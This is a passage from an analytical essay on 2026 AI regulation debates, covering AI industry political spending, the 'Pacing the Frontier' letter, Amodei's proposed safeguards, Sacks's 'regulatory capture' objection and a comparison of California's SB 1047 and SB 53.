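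Win rates are a poor guide to any of this because, as White (2026) explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, such groups spread small sums over candidates who are certain to win and then advertise their success. Her best figures are for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network on which Leading the Future modelled itself. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. White is a long-standing critic of both industries and Sledge writes for a left-wing investigative outlet, but their totals come from public filings.

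### A letter about brakes

On 28 July 2026, employees of competing AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, with 1,171 signatures. They wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, that progress could then be too fast for anyone to understand or control the results, and that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. They wanted the American government to work with other countries on the technology and rules that would let people "deliberately pace" such research.

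Asking for a way to slow AI development is different from asking for a slowdown. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that the open letter's signatories did not call for a pause. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi, who would have gone further, also read the letter as a request for preparation. Yet a CNN story, which ABC7 Los Angeles ran as *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), said the signatories had urged the government to slow development. This difference is easy to lose when a headline presents only two positions.

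The signatories did not all hold the same view either. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race" and wrote that people must coordinate to survive. Laura Weidinger of Google, known for her research on the social harms of language models, wanted assurances that AI would serve the public interest, since it might be as transformational as electricity. That comparison is usually made by people who think AI is a normal technology. The chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also signed, and few people would call all three doomers.

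By July the administration had also held back products of the two leading laboratories, although AFP's guide associates the White House with accelerationists. Anthropic had suspended two of its models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had delayed the full release of one of its own after officials judged that it had similar capabilities. Fortune suggested that the signatories had chosen their words carefully because of these recent actions.

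### Amodei's plan

Amodei called for a slower pace in an essay on 12 September, and Altman agreed within hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) described the day's endorsements from the four biggest laboratories as a break with years of feuding. Three days later, ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither Trump nor Congress was in a hurry. On 29 September, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), six companies signed an accord at the White House with voluntary commitments to internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described the terms as to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

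On 30 November Amodei called for legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) he wrote that pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might get there first and because the benefits would be large. He also rejected the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, which is roughly what many people mean by p(doom). *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) details the five principles that Amodei wanted in the legislation.

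- **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess every frontier model from the moment they started training it or using it internally, because an unreleased model can also go wrong or fall into a thief's hands.
- **Testing.** Government agencies, or testers they license, would check for dangers such as help with biological weapons. The government could block a release or a training run.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders would work inside the laboratories with the access of an employee, much as bank examiners do.
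- **Waiting periods.** A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
- **Thresholds.** A model that reached a certain level of capability could go no further until its safety and security matched. Amodei preferred this to a limit on computing power because it rewards companies for making models safer.

Anthropic took some of these steps itself. It adopted a 14-day waiting period, which Parekh points out is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei proposes for everyone. It also delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks. Investors did not seem alarmed, since the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading.

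Amodei's plan lies between the two camps' positions. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute launched an open letter calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. It gathered over 50,000 signatures, and the AI Safety Newsletter described it as the work of a bipartisan coalition. The White House preferred a voluntary accord. Amodei rejected the prohibition and wanted more than the accord, but commentators still argued over his plan as if he had joined one camp or the other. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) had "Stop us, please!" in its headline, although Amodei had said in the essay that he opposed stopping. From the other side, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), in *National Review*, reported that the proposals had met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

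### "Regulatory capture"

David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's biggest firms shape the rules to suit themselves. He argued that testing and auditing are fixed costs. If they came to $20 million a year, a company with $40 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on them, while a start-up with $20 million in revenue would spend all of it. Sacks also said the system could not work for the "long tail" of small models that businesses customise for themselves.

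The objection is sound as economics, but it applies to the plan only if the rules reach small companies. Amodei wrote about frontier models, and most customised business software would never come near the threshold. The difficult case is a small company that trains a dangerous model cheaply, because a threshold based on capability would cover it and one based on spending would not. Lawmakers could exempt firms below a certain revenue, but VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, which people can download and strip of their safeguards. Every exemption that meets Sacks's objection therefore leaves a gap that worries those advocates. This is an ordinary regulatory problem, and people can argue about where to draw the line without settling whether AI will kill everybody.

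*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks also challenged the laboratories in September to slow down, since they need nobody's permission to do so. Anthropic's delay shows that he was partly right, as does OpenAI's disclosure that it paused training its most capable models in September. But a company that waits six weeks gives its rivals time to gain on it, which is why the July signatories wanted a common arrangement and why Amodei wrote that only a legal mandate could make everyone comply.

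Sacks also has a positive proposal, which the label "accelerationist" hides. According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Sacks wants product liability to discipline the industry, so that companies pay for the harm their products do and no agency has to approve those products first. This is close to Pinker's view, and the European Union has moved partly in the same direction with stricter product liability rules that cover software and apply from 9 December 2026. Amodei does not reject liability either. He says that obeying regulations should not protect a company from lawsuits, and that regulation and liability should work together.

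So the two men's real disagreement is over whether liability is enough. Liability suits harms that leave a victim who can sue and a defendant who can pay. It works less well for a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth, because a firm that can lose only what it owns has too little reason to prevent anything larger. It works worst for extinction, because no one would be left to sue. Requiring approval before release suits those cases better, but it relies on officials to recognise a dangerous model in advance, and they may be slow, wrong or too close to the companies. Few of the exchanges about doomers and cartels addressed these trade-offs.

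People on both sides of American politics made the charge of regulatory capture. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), published by the conservative opinion site The Patriot Post, told the companies to stop pretending they needed relief from antitrust law so they could "form a cartel". On the left, Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, called Trump a fool for saying AI needed no regulation, but warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Noah and Sacks both distrust the companies but disagree about whether the government should act, and the two-camp frame cannot show that combination.

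Parekh thinks the most far-reaching idea in the argument, a power to stop a training run even without an imminent danger, got the least attention. He also contrasts Amodei with OpenAI's leaders, Altman and Brockman, who published their own essay on the same day. They wanted shared limits on how far AI's abilities may exceed people's, but they named no government role and no means of enforcement. Brockman's position is stranger still, since he is also one of the biggest donors to the network that campaigns for light regulation. VandeHei and Allen presented the two essays as a single plea.

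By early December Congress had passed nothing. The lame-duck Congress had a month left, any bill would need the signature of a president who feared losing ground to China, and *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) found that lawmakers and White House officials had come to see the industry's leaders as a political liability. Those reasons are enough to explain why no bill passed. The labels made the plan harder to understand, but there is no sign yet that they affected the outcome.

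### Who organised whom?

Each side also accused the other of manufacturing its support. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, a nonprofit that campaigns for scrutiny of AI companies, argued that industry was behind much of the September backlash against safety advocates. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) he describes collecting more than 10,000 tweets with the help of AI tools, picking out dozens of accounts and sorting their posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or tying AI safety to the "woke left". All nine spiked just after Coxon's resignation. Many of the accounts belonged to, or had ties to, Leading the Future, Andreessen's firm, the White House and the podcast *All-In*, which Sacks co-hosts. Johnston acknowledges that others had no known connection to the industry, and that a few were left-wing critics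 who dismissed the fears as hype.

Johnston's evidence shows that people with money at stake supplied much of the loudest criticism. It does not show how much of the backlash came from them, because he began by searching for accounts that were promoting it. The spike is also weak evidence of coordination, since Coxon's posts had 173 million views and critics who had never spoken to one another would also have replied in the same week. Johnston counts the claim that existing liability law can replace regulation as one of the nine attacks, although it is a serious policy position that some people hold for good reasons. Here he treats an argument as a sign of which side somebody is on, as he accuses his opponents of doing.

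Sacks made the opposite claim. He suggested that Coxon's resignation had been "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Sacks, who invests in technology companies and advises the president, told CBS News that the fear was "becoming a panic". Some facts make his suspicion reasonable. Rich donors have funded AI safety for years, campaigners pay video makers, and, according to the Thai news site RYT9, two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the July letter. Encode had also co-sponsored SB 1047.

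But the letter came six weeks before Coxon resigned, and its signatories included executives and senior researchers at rival companies, who needed neither the money nor the publicity. Organisers can collect signatures from people who sincerely hold the views they sign. Sacks offered no documents to support his suggestion about the resignation. There is good evidence that rich backers on both sides pay to amplify views people already hold. Neither Johnston nor Sacks has shown that anyone took money to say something they did not believe. Proving that would require payment records or written instructions.

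### Three cases the frame did not decide

In the summer of 2025 Republican leaders tried to use Trump's large budget bill to impose a ten-year moratorium on AI regulation by American states. The House of Representatives passed the bill with the moratorium in it. In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied the moratorium to federal money for broadband, and a compromise cut it to five years with exceptions for laws that protect children. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, accepted the compromise and then rejected it because she thought it would not protect children or her state's musicians, whose voices Tennessee law guards against imitation. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

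Sorting senators into doomers and boosters would not have predicted that vote. The moratorium had money, the White House and the fear of China behind it, but it lost to a coalition with other concerns. Republican governors and state attorneys general of both parties opposed it because they did not want Washington to overrule them. The margin exaggerates the consensus, since even Cruz voted to remove his own proposal once it had no chance. The dispute continued, and Trump later signed an executive order to curb state AI laws.

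The European Union's ban on "nudification" apps, which use AI to make naked pictures of real people, is a simpler case. Early in 2026, users of Elon Musk's chatbot Grok flooded the social network X with sexualised images of women and children. The EU put the ban into the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to its AI Act, and the European Commission announced that it had begun to apply in December. The same amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028. In the two-camp frame, the delay counts as a win for the boosters, but the ban does not count as a win for the doomers because it has nothing to do with superintelligence. The ban was an easy case, though, since hardly anybody will defend such apps in public.

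California's SB 53 is the most instructive of the three because it can be compared with SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. After the veto, he sought advice from a group of experts whose leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed the bill. Wiener then wrote SB 53, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million | Over 10²⁶ calculations, with the heaviest duties for companies with revenue above $500 million |
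| Safety plan | Write it, follow it and hire auditors | Publish it and follow it |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| If things go wrong | Attorney general can sue over critical harms | Fines of up to $1 million for breaking the law's rules |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |

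The two bills had the same author, went to the same governor and were both mainly concerned with catastrophic risk. The words "doomer" and "accelerationist" were at least as common in 2025 as in 2024. The content changed from a duty to prevent disasters to a duty to tell the public about precautions. That change lends some support to Newsom's stated reasons for the veto, though SB 53 still covers only large models, a feature he had criticised in the first bill. Anthropic also endorsed SB 53 outright, and the attempt in Congress to block state laws had given California a reason to act, so the comparison cannot prove that the labels made no difference in 2024. But if the two-camp frame had been enough to defeat the first bill, it should have caused more trouble for the second.

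### What would show that the frame changed an outcome

An experiment could test whether the labels move the people who make laws. Researchers would give congressional staff the same summary of a bill, tell half of them that "AI safety advocates" had written it and the other half that "auditors and engineers" had, and compare their support. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in support from 50% to 35%, each group would need about

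7.84 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.65) ÷ 0.15² ≈ 166 people,

where 7.84 is the standard multiplier for a test at the 5% level. Congress has 535 voting members with a staff each, so the study is feasible. A difference would show that a label can change an opinion, although a staffer who marks down a bill in a questionnaire may still advise her employer to vote for it.

Showing that a label influenced a law would require records from inside the process. The most convincing would be an email or meeting minutes showing that an official dropped a clause because it "sounds like the doomers", when no company, donor or party leader had objected to it. A legislator's statement that the label led her to vote against the wishes of her party, her donors and her voters would be nearly as convincing. Historians will be able to look for such records when the archives on SB 1047 and the 2025 renamings open.

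In the meantime, comparing countries could help show whether the frame affects law. Euronews's headlines named the two sides differently in different languages, so governments with similar industries and similar fears of China may be hearing the dispute in different terms. If their laws differed along with the vocabulary, even after accounting for which party was in power, there would be stronger evidence that the frame had an influence. The renaming of the British institute is the closest thing to an example so far, though an effect on its name is easier to show than an effect on its work.
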